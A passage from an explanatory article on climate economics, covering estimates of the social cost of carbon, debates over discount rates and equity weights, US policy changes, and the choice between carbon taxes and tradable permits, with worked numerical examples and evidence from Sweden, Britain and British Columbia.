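| Bilal and Känzig | 2% rate of time preference | over 1,200 | 399–2,015 |

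The DICE figure is low mostly because of its discount rate. With a constant rate of 2%, Barrage and Nordhaus get $176, close to the figures from Rennert and colleagues and the EPA. Discounting cannot explain the much higher figure from Bilal and Känzig, who get more than $370 with any plausible rate.

The rest of the gap depends largely on whether damage lasts. If a heatwave lowers a country's output by 1% this year and the economy catches up next year, the country loses 1% of one year's output. If the heatwave instead reduces growth and the economy never catches up, the country loses 1% every year from then on. In the studies that Moore and colleagues collected, estimates in the top tenth were much more likely than the others to include lasting damage. Discounting explained 25% of the variation they could account for, the choice of model 24%, and lasting damage 13%.

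The $283 figure also has weaknesses. It is twice what the surveyed experts considered the best estimate. Few or no studies include all the features those experts prefer, so the model averages over studies that include only some. When Moore and colleagues used a simpler statistical method to combine the same evidence, the average rose to $633. Everyone they surveyed had also published estimates of the social cost of carbon, so the survey presumably underrepresents people who think making such estimates is misguided.

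The literature could be biased upwards as well. Tol's *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2025) considers whether researchers publish and cite high estimates more readily than low ones. If they do, giving every published study equal weight would make the average too high.

### Deaths, species and tipping points

Almost half of the $185 estimate by Rennert and colleagues comes from deaths, so the result depends heavily on the dollar value they assign to each death. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Rennert and colleagues use a value of about $10 million for the United States.

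They adjust this value in proportion to each country's income per person. A death in a country with a tenth of America's income per person therefore counts as $1 million, so ten deaths there count the same as one American death. One remedy is to give more weight to a dollar of harm when the victim is poor. In the studies Moore and colleagues examined, such weights more than doubled the social cost of carbon on average. The experts they surveyed disagreed more about this change than about any other.

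Species are harder to price, because nobody buys or sells most of them. Rennert and colleagues leave out biodiversity, along with conflict, migration and lost productivity at work, and expect that including these would raise their estimate. DICE treats everything people consume as a single good, so in effect enough extra cars and phones can make up for a dead coral reef. If they can't, nature becomes more valuable as people grow richer and less of it remains. Models that allow for this give figures roughly 50% higher.

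A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes by itself, often irreversibly. An ice sheet, for instance, may keep collapsing even if warming stops. The model used by Rennert and colleagues includes a rapid collapse of Antarctic ice but no other such change. DICE includes the cost of tipping points in its quadratic damage function, which spreads that cost smoothly over all temperatures. This may be a reasonable average, but it hides the possibility that one more tonne does almost nothing while another sets off a collapse.

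### Fat tails

The American economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that unlikely catastrophes could matter more than everything else in the calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a tonne does $100 of damage, a 9% chance that it does $1,000, a 0.9% chance that it does $10,000, and so on. Each outcome is ten times worse than the last and ten times less likely, so each adds $90 to the expected damage, and the total has no limit. Statisticians say that this distribution has a fat tail. If the chance of $100 of damage were instead 99%, and each worse outcome were a hundred times less likely than the one before, the expected damage would be only $110.

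Weitzman's own argument was about consumption. In a standard model of well-being, an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) to a person who consumes C, where η is a positive number, so its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. To decide how much to sacrifice now for the future, economists need the expected value of C^(−η) at future levels of consumption. Weitzman assumed that people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Under that assumption, the probability of ever larger losses falls too slowly to offset the rising value of a dollar. The expected value is therefore infinite, which would mean giving up almost everything today to make the future slightly safer.

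He called this the "dismal theorem". He did not think people should give up almost everything, and showed that the infinity disappears once there is a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be. But the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which is hard to determine from climate data. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis that focuses on the most likely outcomes can be badly misleading.

Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only with both a fat tail and a measure of well-being under which people would pay any amount to avoid even a minute chance of having nothing. People do not behave like that, since they cross roads and fly in aeroplanes. The same reasoning would justify unlimited spending to prevent every other possible catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike. Nordhaus added that governments can learn as they go, and act more forcefully if the climate turns out to be very sensitive.

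His first point refutes the claim that the expected loss is infinite, but it does not show how large a finite loss might be. The point about learning is weaker for carbon dioxide than for most dangers, because the gas stays in the air long after people discover their mistake. Published estimates of the social cost of carbon do have a fat tail. Moore and colleagues found that their distribution has a finite average but an infinite variance, so a few very high estimates can greatly change the average.

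In 2013 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably cause 1.5–4.5 °C of warming. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5–4 °C, which makes the worst outcomes look less likely. On its own, this is a reason to do less. But *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action*, by Freeman, Groom and colleagues, points out that better evidence can also change the minds of people who discounted the earlier report. A policymaker who wasn't persuaded by the 2013 range may be more willing to invest in clean energy after seeing the narrower one.

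### Pindyck's criticism

In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck wrote that we can learn "very little" about climate policy from integrated assessment models, and called them "close to useless" for policy analysis. He argued that modelers can choose the discount rate, and with it the result. The damage functions had no basis in theory or evidence, because no one has observed a modern economy at 4 °C. The models also provided no information about catastrophes, which he considered the most important part of the problem. The equations and decimal places made the results look much more scientific than they were.

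Some of this still applies to DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus chose a quadratic curve largely because other reviews had done so, and about a sixth of the damage at 3 °C comes from their own adjustment. They reply that a simple model can show clearly what people give up today for the sake of the future, and that models aren't meant to copy the world exactly.

The criticism of damage functions applies less to Rennert and colleagues, whose functions draw on studies of actual deaths and harvests. They also avoid false precision by giving a range of $44 to $413, although officials tend to quote only the average. Their work is more open to the criticism about catastrophes. The range also assumes their own model and discount rate, so it leaves out the disagreements that separate an estimate of $66 from one of $1,200.

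Pindyck himself supported a carbon tax because he thought that not knowing the size of the damage was no reason to treat it as zero. An American court had already reached a similar conclusion.

### How governments use the figure

In 2008 a federal appeals court in California reviewed new fuel economy standards for light trucks. The government had counted what the standards would cost carmakers but had given no value to the reduction in carbon dioxide, arguing that the value was too uncertain. The court ruled that there was a range of possible values but that the value was "certainly not zero". In 2010 a group of federal agencies published common estimates of this value for use in regulation.

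A rule that costs $8 billion and prevents 100 million tonnes of emissions fails a cost-benefit test if the social cost of carbon is $51 a tonne, but passes easily at $190. American agencies have used the figure to assess more than 60 major regulations, according to Rennert and colleagues, including efficiency standards for appliances and limits on emissions from vehicles and power stations. The benefits of these regulations come to more than $1 trillion (Bressler, *The mortality cost of carbon*, 2021).

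The official figure has changed with each president. Donald Trump's first administration counted mainly damage within the United States, which reduced the figure to between $1 and $7 a tonne. The Biden administration returned to counting global damage and used an interim value of $51 until the EPA proposed $190 in 2022, as E&E News' *EPA floats sharply increased social cost of carbon* reported. Louisiana, Missouri and other states sued over the interim value, but federal appeals courts ruled that the states lacked standing because the figure alone had not harmed them.

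On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the group of agencies and withdrew its estimates. The order criticised the calculation as having a poor scientific basis and no foundation in legislation, and directed the EPA to consider removing it from federal decisions. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions only where a law plainly requires it. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington.

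An executive order can direct agencies but cannot change the laws that courts apply to them. Congress has never set a social cost of carbon or generally required agencies to use one. But the law forbids arbitrary decisions, and in 2008 the court found it arbitrary to count a rule's costs while leaving out its main climate benefit. The administration's argument that the damage is too uncertain to price is much like the one the court rejected. An agency that relies on it could also lose, at least in the western states where that ruling is binding.

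The reversal does not apply to state governments. California, Minnesota and New York have official figures, and Virginia's governor included the social cost of carbon in a new energy plan in October 2026 (Pope, 2026, *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*). Canada and Germany also use the figure. Germany's environment agency gives extra weight to harm suffered by poor people. Its main estimate is $223 a tonne, and its second estimate, which counts the well-being of future generations as fully as that of people alive today, is $777.

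## Discounting future damage

Germany's two official figures cover the same damage, but the second is about three and a half times the first because it is calculated by giving equal weight to the well-being of present and future people.

Discounting has such large effects because it compounds. Damage of $1 million ten years from now has a present value of about $820,000 at a discount rate of 2% and $744,000 at 3%. For damage in 100 years, the values are $138,000 and $52,000. In 200 years they are $19,000 and $2,700, so one percentage point changes the present value sevenfold. (All these rates are on top of inflation.) Much of the harm from carbon dioxide comes late. New York State raised its official figure for this harm from $40 a tonne to $125 by using a rate of 2% instead of 3%, according to Nesje, Drupp and colleagues in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational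 Discount Rate*.

### The Ramsey rule

The usual way of choosing a discount rate goes back to Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), in which he asked how much of its income a nation should save. He distinguished discounting money from discounting well-being. A person who expects to be richer next year may value next year's pound less than today's, even if she cares just as much about next year's happiness.

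Suppose again that an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) to a person who consumes C. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. Let δ be the yearly rate at which a planner reduces the weight on future well-being merely because it is in the future. An extra dollar t years from now then adds

e^(−δt) × Cₜ^(−η)

to total well-being, as the planner judges it today. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, then Cₜ = C₀e^(gt). Dividing by the value of an extra dollar today, C₀^(−η), gives

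e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

A future dollar therefore loses value at the yearly rate

r = δ + ηg

The Ramsey rule sets the discount rate at δ + ηg. The first term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, or impatience. The second, ηg, is the rate at which an extra dollar loses value to people as they grow richer. Even a planner with no impatience would discount future dollars if she expected growth. At 2% growth a year, people in a century will be about seven times as rich as people today, so with η = 1 an extra dollar will be worth about a seventh as much to them.

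The rule also provides a test of whether a society is saving enough. If investments return more than r, investing another dollar for later generations raises total well-being, so people should save more. In an economy that saves the ideal amount, the return on investment equals δ + ηg. An economist can therefore choose δ and η on ethical grounds and calculate r, or observe returns in the market and choose δ and η to match them.

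### Stern and Nordhaus

The Stern Review chose its discount rate on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus based his on market rates. The Stern Review set δ at 0.1% and η at 1 and assumed growth of 1.3% a year, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) argued that the Stern Review's call for immediate, drastic emissions cuts depended on a near-zero δ combined with a particular measure of well-being. His own model used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which give a rate of 5.5% with growth of 2%.

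| Assumptions | δ | η | g | r | $1 million of damage in 100 years counts today as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| Stern's δ, Nordhaus's η and g | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus's δ, Stern's η and g | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |

The same damage counts more than 50 times as much under Stern's assumptions as under Nordhaus's. Impatience (δ) accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their discount rates, although most of the later debate was about it. The other 2.7 points come from different assumptions about how much richer people will be and how much less an extra dollar will be worth to them as a result.

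Neither rate is fixed. Nordhaus's rate falls as growth slows, and *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts his long-term rate at 4.5%, at which the damage in the table would be worth about $12,300. In 1994 he used a δ of 3% and an η of 1, which with 2% growth gives a rate of 5%. He later halved δ to 1.5% and doubled η to 2, but the rate barely changed because he was matching the same market returns.

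The Stern Review's discount rate also depends on growth, which depends on the climate. Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, blamed "serious analytical errors" in the debate partly on too little attention to how large the damage could be. If warming shrank consumption by 1% a year for a century, then with δ = 0.1% and η = 2 the discount rate would be −1.9%. Damage of $1 million at the end of that century would count as $6.8 million today, because the people suffering it would be poorer than we are. A planner who values a catastrophe using a discount rate based on steady growth is assuming that the catastrophe won't happen.

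### Whether later people count for less

At Nordhaus's δ of 1.5%, the well-being of someone alive in 100 years counts less than a quarter as much as that of an equally rich person today. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick rejected any such reduction, writing that the date of a person's life "cannot affect the value of his happiness" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, 2019). Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination.

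Sidgwick allowed for one complication, that future people may never exist. A small chance each year that humanity dies out enters the calculation exactly as δ does. The Stern Review's 0.1% comes from this risk and implies a nearly 10% chance that humanity will not survive the next century.

The usual objection to a very low δ is that it demands too much of people alive today. Ramsey's own illustration had a family with an income of £500 a year saving about £300 of it, and he admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. In a simple economy where investments always return μ, the ideal share of income to save is

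s = (μ − δ) / (ημ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, with a return of 5%, the Stern Review's parameters imply that everyone should save 98% of their income, however poor they are to begin with. Nordhaus's 1994 values imply a savings rate of 40%.

That is a serious problem for the Stern Review's combination of parameters, but a smaller one for Sidgwick's principle. Keeping δ at 0.1% and raising η to 2 halves the ideal saving rate to 49%, because a higher η gives more weight to the present generation, which is poorer than later ones. The simple economy also has no technological progress, so people in it can get richer only by saving. In the real world, later generations will inherit inventions as well as capital, which is one reason to save less for them.

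Another argument for impatience is mathematical. Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond studied ways of ranking endless streams of well-being, with one number for each generation. They looked for a measure that rises whenever one generation gains and none loses, and that changes only slightly when the streams do. Any such measure must give later generations less weight. But the result applies to a world that is certain to last forever, and it doesn't determine how large δ should be, so it cannot justify choosing 1.5% over 0.1%.

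In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn criticise the review for ignoring a tradition, dating back to David Hume, in which people may care more about those close to them than about strangers. On this view, parents who favour their children over people born in 2200 are not making a mistake. Beckerman and Hepburn think most of the world's public would agree. But closeness doesn't fade at a constant yearly rate. A person may care less about her great-grandchildren than about her children, but she has no obvious reason to care less about strangers born in 2300 than about those born in 2200. The same partiality would also let her discount foreigners alive now.

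### What market interest rates reveal

Nordhaus's case for discounting at market returns rests on what money could earn if invested, so it does not require anyone to care less about the future. At a return of 5.5%, $4,700 invested today grows to $1 million in a century. A government that spends $50,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years could instead invest the money and leave the victims more than $10 million, which is what it should do if it cares about them.

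This works only if somebody makes the investment, leaves it alone for a century and pays the proceeds to the people who were harmed. No government has set up such a fund. Money may also be a poor substitute for what the victims lose, such as a submerged island or an extinct species.

The result also depends on which return economists use. From 1900 to 2016, short-term government bills around the world returned an average of 0.8% a year after inflation, and government bonds 1.8%, according to figures that Drupp and colleagues cite. Shares earned much more, partly because investors want a reward for taking risks. At 1.8%, $1 million of damage in 100 years counts as about $168,000, much closer to Stern's result than to Nordhaus's. The right comparison depends on the futures in which cutting emissions prevents the most damage. If people are poor in those futures, cutting emissions resembles insurance,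 which people buy even though it loses them money on average. If rapid growth has made people rich, cutting emissions is more like owning shares and should earn a similar return.

Stern also objected that economists overlook the problems with market information. Interest rates reflect how people alive today trade off their own money, usually over a few decades. People who will be born in 2100 cannot borrow or lend today, so their welfare affects these rates only if someone alive now saves on their behalf. Market returns also leave out climate damage. A coal plant that earns its owners 8% a year may return far less to society, so the observed return overstates how much investment benefits future generations.

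A weaker form of the opportunity-cost argument holds despite these objections. A government with a limited budget for helping the future should still prefer the project that helps most per dollar. But it can't determine from market rates how large that budget should be.

### Declining rates

When the right discount rate is uncertain, using the average of the plausible rates understates the expected present value of future damage. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. Damage of $1 million in 100 years has a present value of about $370,000 at 1% and $1,200 at 7%, so its expected present value is roughly $185,000. At the average rate, 4%, it would be only about $20,000. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same answer as averaging the two present values. This equivalent rate is 3.5% for damage ten years away and 1.2% for damage 300 years away. It falls as the damage gets further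 away because the present value at 7% shrinks faster than the present value at 1%, and so contributes less to the average.

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied this reasoning to the discount rates suggested by 2,160 economists, which ranged from −3% to 27% and averaged about 4%. He found that even if each economist believes in a constant rate, their disagreement makes the effective rate fall considerably over time. Britain, France, Norway and Denmark have adopted declining rates for assessing public projects.

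Averaging in this way makes sense if economists disagree about something that time will reveal, such as future returns on capital. It is harder to justify if they disagree about δ, since no later discovery will show who was right. Ramsey had noticed another difficulty with a rate that falls with distance in time. People in 1928 would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at a low rate, while people alive in 2000 would compare them at a high one and might abandon the earlier generation's plan. If the rate falls only because of uncertainty, though, the later generation may have good reason to change the plan, because it will know more.

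Uncertainty about growth gives a separate reason for a lower rate. If growth varies randomly from year to year with variance σ², the Ramsey rule becomes

r = δ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

where g is now average growth. With η = 2 and a standard deviation of 4%, the last term takes about half a percentage point off the rate. People who might turn out poorer than expected have a reason to put more aside. If bad years tend to follow bad years, the uncertainty builds up and the reduction grows with the time horizon.

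Weitzman was sceptical of the Stern Review's low discount rate. But in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he also argued that economists are much less sure of the right rate for climate damage than they admit.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They asked each what discount rate to use for public projects that affect future generations, and separately for values of δ, η and g. Of the 197 who took part, 185 gave numbers. The recommended rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2% and an average of 2.3%. More than three quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%.

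They agreed much less about the reasons. The most common value for δ was zero, and 38% of respondents put it at 0.1% or less, in line with Ramsey and Stern. But the average was 1.1%, and one respondent chose 8%. Drupp and colleagues therefore rejected the UN climate panel's claim of a broad consensus for a δ at or near zero. Most respondents thought both ethics and market returns should influence the discount rate, with more weight on ethics. Someone who relied only on market returns would typically recommend a rate two percentage points higher than someone who relied only on ethics.

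Most of the economists also did not follow the simple Ramsey rule. Their own values for δ, η and g implied an average rate of about 3.5%, more than a percentage point above the rates they recommended. Their comments explain some of the gap. Those who mentioned uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 points lower than the others, and those who mentioned the growing scarcity of nature recommended rates about one point lower.

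Nesje and colleagues later put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting. Of the 29 who replied, only 15 would give any numbers. Their average rate was the same as the economists', 2.27%, and all but one of those who gave a range would accept 2%. The philosophers' median δ was zero, against 0.5% for the economists. Many philosophers rejected the approach of adding up well-being. When Nesje and colleagues put either group's median views into an updated version of DICE, the social cost of carbon for 2020 came to just over $200 a tonne.

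The agreement on 2% is useful to a government that needs a defensible number, but it's weaker as evidence that 2% is correct. Fewer than a third of the economists gave numbers, researchers in developing countries were probably underrepresented, and people who reach the same figure from incompatible premises haven't confirmed one another's reasoning.

### Poorer countries and foreigners

The Ramsey rule treats each generation as one average person, but the people harmed by climate change are often poorer than those who pay to prevent it. If a farmer's family lives on $2,000 a person today and its income grows by 2% a year, her descendants will have about $14,500 each in a century. They will be much richer than she is, but still poorer than most Americans are now. A typical American who gives up a dollar today to save them a dollar is therefore helping people worse off than himself. The usual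 reason for discounting is that future people will be richer than those who pay. Here they will be poorer, so the same reasoning gives their dollar more weight than his.

Equity weights deal with this by applying η between people as well as over time. A dollar lost by a person with $60,000 a year counts as one dollar, while a dollar lost by a person with $3,000 a year counts as 20^η dollars, which is $20 when η is 1 and $400 when η is 2. When η is 1, the weights also cancel the effect of valuing deaths in proportion to national income, so a death counts equally in every country.

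An economist who discounts the future because later generations will be richer has already accepted that a dollar matters less to the rich. It is hard to see why the same reasoning shouldn't apply between countries. The main argument against the weights is that governments don't use them elsewhere. A finance ministry that valued a poor foreigner's dollar at $20 would have to send much of its budget abroad. Supporters can answer that foreign aid is a gift, whereas climate damage is a harm that emitters inflict. One philosopher in the survey by Nesje and colleagues also treated harm differently, setting η at 0 for wrongful harm such as climate change and at 1.5 for everything else. A value of 0 removes the discount for future people being richer, but it also removes any extra weight for the poor.

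Some governments have also left out most damage in other countries. At a discount rate of 3%, the choice to count worldwide or mainly domestic damage accounts for most of the gap between the Biden administration's estimate of $51 a tonne and the first Trump administration's $7. Raising the rate to 7% lowered the Trump estimate to $1. Together, the two choices changed the figure about fiftyfold without any new evidence about the climate.

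The case for counting only domestic damage is that Americans pay for American regulations, and their government's job is to serve them. But even a domestic count should include harm to Americans from damage abroad, through trade, migration or conflict, which is difficult to estimate. If all governments ignore damage abroad, they are in the same position as the ten identical countries, which would all gain if they all counted the full amount. But one country cannot make the others do so by going first, so self-interest alone supports a global figure only if others are likely to respond. A government that thinks it wrong to harm foreigners has a reason to use the global figure whatever other countries do.

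A government can take some of what it needs to price carbon from markets, such as the return on safe bonds. But market data can't determine how much weight to give to people who haven't been born, or to a poor foreigner's loss, so any official price includes somebody's ethical judgement on both. The price still isn't arbitrary, because most of the surveyed economists could accept a discount rate of 1% to 3%, which rules out both a rate of 7% and a carbon price near zero.

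## Carbon taxes and tradable permits

A government can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide and charge emitters that amount as a tax on each tonne. Alternatively, it can decide how many tonnes to allow, issue a permit for each one and let firms trade them, a system known as cap-and-trade. Both policies put a price on emissions, which firms compare with the cost of emitting less.

### The price at which gas beats coal

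Suppose coal power costs $30 per megawatt-hour and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide, while gas power costs $45 and emits 0.4 tonnes. Without a carbon price, a power company burns coal. If it has to pay p dollars a tonne, coal power costs 30 + p and gas power costs 45 + 0.4p. The costs are equal when 0.6p = 15, so gas becomes cheaper once the carbon price exceeds $25 a tonne. Each tonne avoided also costs $25, since the company spends $15 more on power to emit 0.6 tonnes less.

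Solar power with batteries, at $60 per megawatt-hour and no emissions, adds a second threshold:

| Carbon price per tonne | Coal | Gas | Solar with batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | $45 | $60 |
| $20 | $50 | $53 | $60 |
| $30 | $60 | $57 | $60 |
| $50 | $80 | $65 | $60 |

Solar becomes cheaper than gas at a carbon price of $37.50 a tonne. Between the two thresholds, the company switches from coal to gas but not to solar.

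The thresholds also shift with fuel prices. If a shortage raises the cost of gas power to $75, gas is cheaper than coal only when the carbon price exceeds $75. The same carbon price can therefore shut down coal plants one year and leave them running the next, unless solar power is available to replace them.

Britain had the right conditions for a switch from coal to gas. It already had gas plants with spare capacity, and in 2013 it began charging power stations a carbon tax on top of the price of their European permits. From 2015 the tax was £18 a tonne. Coal's share of Britain's electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to 5% in 2018. Marion Leroutier (2022) compared Britain's power sector with a weighted average of other European countries' and estimated that the tax lowered the sector's annual emissions by an average of 20–26% between 2013 and 2017.

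### Cutting where it is cheapest

Emitters face very different costs for avoiding emissions. Suppose a paper mill can avoid its first tonne for €2, its second for €4 and so on, so that tonne number a costs €2a. A cement works has fewer options, and its tonne number b costs €8b. A government wants the two to avoid 50 tonnes in total. If it orders each to avoid 25, the mill spends about €625 and the cement works about €2,500, for a total of about €3,125.

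With a tax of €80 a tonne, the mill avoids 40 tonnes and the cement works 10, because each keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost it more than €80. Together they avoid the same 50 tonnes for €2,000, of which the mill spends €1,600 and the cement works €400. No other way of dividing the cuts would cost less, because moving a tonne of cuts from one firm to the other would replace a cut that costs less than €80 with one that costs more.

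The government could get the same result by giving each firm permits for 25 tonnes less than it emits. The cement works would then buy 15 permits from the mill at €80 each. This costs the cement works €1,200 but saves it €2,100 on emissions cuts, while the mill earns €1,200 for extra cuts that cost it €975. To hit 50 tonnes with a tax, the government would have to work out the €80 price in advance, whereas with permits the firms find it by trading.

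The EU has run a tradable permit system since 2005. Each permit allows the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another greenhouse gas that causes as much warming. The system covers around 40% of the EU's emissions, mostly from power stations, industry and aviation, according to *Q&A*, a Carbon Brief explainer (Dwyer, 2026). Companies buy about 57% of the permits at auction and receive the rest free. The auctions raised around €43 billion in 2025.

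A free permit still gives its owner a reason to cut emissions, because a firm that uses the permit cannot sell it. If a steelworks can avoid emitting a tonne of CO2 for €50 and permits sell for €80, it gains €30 by cutting the emissions and selling the permit. But the number of free permits an EU plant receives depends on how much it produces, so each extra tonne of steel brings in more permits. This discourages steelmakers from moving production abroad. It also keeps steel cheaper than its climate damage warrants, which gives builders less reason to economise on it.

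### Weitzman's formula

If a government knew exactly what it would cost firms to cut emissions, a tax and a cap would be equivalent. In the town whose generators should sell 30 megawatt-hours instead of 40, for example, 30 permits would trade at €20 each, the same as the ideal tax. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which works better when the government has to guess those costs. He dismissed the argument that setting a price takes less information, since finding the right price requires the same knowledge as finding the right quantity. But a tax fixes the cost of the last tonne avoided and leaves the number of tonnes uncertain, while a cap fixes the number of tonnes and leaves that cost uncertain.

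Let q be the amount of emissions avoided, B(q) the benefit and C(q) the cost. If the marginal benefit and marginal cost are straight lines, and an unpredictable shock can raise or lower the marginal cost, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² is the variance of the shock. C″, the slope of the marginal cost, is positive because avoiding another tonne costs more as cuts get deeper. B″, the slope of the marginal benefit, is negative because avoiding another tonne is worth less when emissions are already lower. The sign of Δ depends only on B″ + C″, so a tax is better if the marginal benefit is flatter than the marginal cost, and a cap is better if the marginal benefit is steeper.

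For example, suppose q is measured in millions of tonnes and the marginal cost is 10q euros, plus or minus €20 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 400. The marginal benefit is 60 − 2q euros. Expected marginal cost equals marginal benefit at 5 million tonnes and €50, so the government chooses either a tax of €50 or a cap that requires cuts of 5 million tonnes.

If costs turn out high, firms that pay the tax avoid only 3 million tonnes. The 2 million tonnes they skip would have cost €60 each on average and been worth €52, so the tax beats the cap by €16 million. If costs turn out low, the firms avoid 7 million tonnes. The extra 2 million cost €40 each on average and are worth €48, and the tax is again better by €16 million. The formula gives the same answer:

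Δ = 400 × (−2 + 10) / (2 × 10²) = 16

Now suppose the marginal benefit falls by €30 for each million tonnes instead of €2, but still passes through the same point. Then Δ = 400 × (−30 + 10) / 200 = −40, so the cap is better by €40 million. Weitzman's example of a steeply falling marginal benefit was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplanes. A government that offered a price per flight might get too few planes, which would be a disaster, or far more than it could use.

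### Why carbon dioxide tends to favour a tax

A year's carbon dioxide emissions, about 43 billion tonnes, are small compared with the more than 3,000 billion tonnes already in the air. If emissions were 10% higher than expected for a year, the extra would add little more than 0.1% to the total, so the next tonne would do almost the same harm as before. The marginal benefit of cutting emissions is therefore nearly flat over a year or even a decade. In *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Weitzman (2018) reported that research on pollutants that accumulate strongly favours taxes for carbon dioxide.

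The early history of the EU's permit price shows what can go wrong with a cap. Governments issued too many permits for the first trading period, which ended in 2007. Firms could not save these permits for the next period, and the price fell almost to zero. The price recovered to nearly €30 in 2008. Then a recession lowered emissions, and by 2013 a permit cost less than €5. The damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide had hardly changed, but firms no longer had any reason to make cuts that cost €10 a tonne. With a tax above €10 a tonne, they would have kept making those cuts through the recession.

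Several arguments favour a cap instead. If the climate has a tipping point, a few extra tonnes could do enormous damage just before it, which would make the marginal benefit of cutting emissions steep. This would be a strong reason for a cap if anybody knew where the tipping point was. As long as it could be anywhere in a wide range, each tonne adds only slightly to the chance of crossing it, and the expected marginal benefit is flat again.

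A more serious objection is that some unexpected changes in the cost of cutting emissions are long-lasting. Larry Karp and Christian Traeger have pointed out that an invention that makes clean power cheaper will reduce emissions for decades. Future warming will then be lower, so a tonne emitted today will do less harm than the government expected when it set the tax, and firms facing that tax will cut emissions too much. Weitzman's formula assumes that unexpected changes in cost are unrelated to the benefits of cutting emissions, which isn't true of lasting changes in technology.

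Taxes and caps also interact differently with other policies. If a city in the EU closes a coal plant, others can use the plant's permits, and total emissions may not fall. Under a tax, the closure reduces emissions by the full amount. Since 2019 the EU has reduced this problem with a reserve that withdraws permits from auctions when too many are in circulation.

Letting firms save permits for later years, or borrow from future allocations, makes prices steadier. Williams's *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* (2002) suggests allowing firms to save permits when the pollutant accumulates. In Weitzman's 2018 model, however, whenever saving and borrowing improve on a fixed cap, a fixed tax is better still. Weitzman acknowledged that the model leaves out long-lived equipment, innovation and the build-up of pollution, all of which matter for the climate.

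A government can also combine the two by setting the number of permits in advance, then selling more if the price rises above a ceiling and fewer if it falls below a floor. With the best choice of permit number, floor and ceiling, this system must do at least as well as a pure tax or a pure cap, because each is a special case of it. California's permit market has both a floor and a ceiling.

The best choice may also depend on who decides. Weitzman noted that if officials set the price while the legislature sets quantities, the price will be easier to adjust, but the officials may give in more readily to special interests. In *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) found that when several governments share a pollution problem, each should still follow the original rule, using its own costs and benefits.

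### What carbon prices have achieved

Emissions from the industries in the EU's carbon trading system have halved since 2005, but the carbon price did not cause all of that fall. Governments also subsidised wind and solar power, and some factories closed in the recession. To isolate the effect of the price, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without it.

Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 at about $30 a tonne and had raised it to more than $130 by 2018. Industry paid much less, so the tax fell mainly on petrol and diesel. To estimate its effect, Julius Andersson's *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (2019) compares Sweden with a "synthetic Sweden", a weighted average of other rich countries. The synthetic Sweden's transport emissions closely followed the real country's from 1960 to 1990. From 1990 to 2005, Sweden's were almost 11% lower on average.

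Sweden had also extended its 25% value-added tax to motor fuel in 1990, and Andersson attributed about 6 of the 11 percentage points to the carbon tax. That division is less certain than the total, because the two taxes took effect at almost the same time and he had to separate their effects using estimates of how drivers respond to prices. He found that Swedes reacted about three times as strongly to the carbon tax as to an equal change in the underlying price of petrol. They may have expected the tax to last, whereas oil prices go up and down. If so, forecasts based on ordinary price changes underestimate the effect of a carbon tax.

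British Columbia's carbon tax began in 2008 at C$10 a tonne and rose to C$30 by 2012. It covered about three quarters of the province's emissions, and the government used the revenue to cut other taxes. Brian Murray and Nicholas Rivers (2015) reviewed the early studies and concluded that the tax had lowered emissions by 5–15% with a negligible effect on the economy. Felix Pretis (2022), however, found that transport emissions had fallen by about 5% but could not detect a clear effect on the province's total emissions. A tax of C$30 a tonne adds only about 7 cents to a litre of petrol, so a small effect is not surprising, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in a single province.

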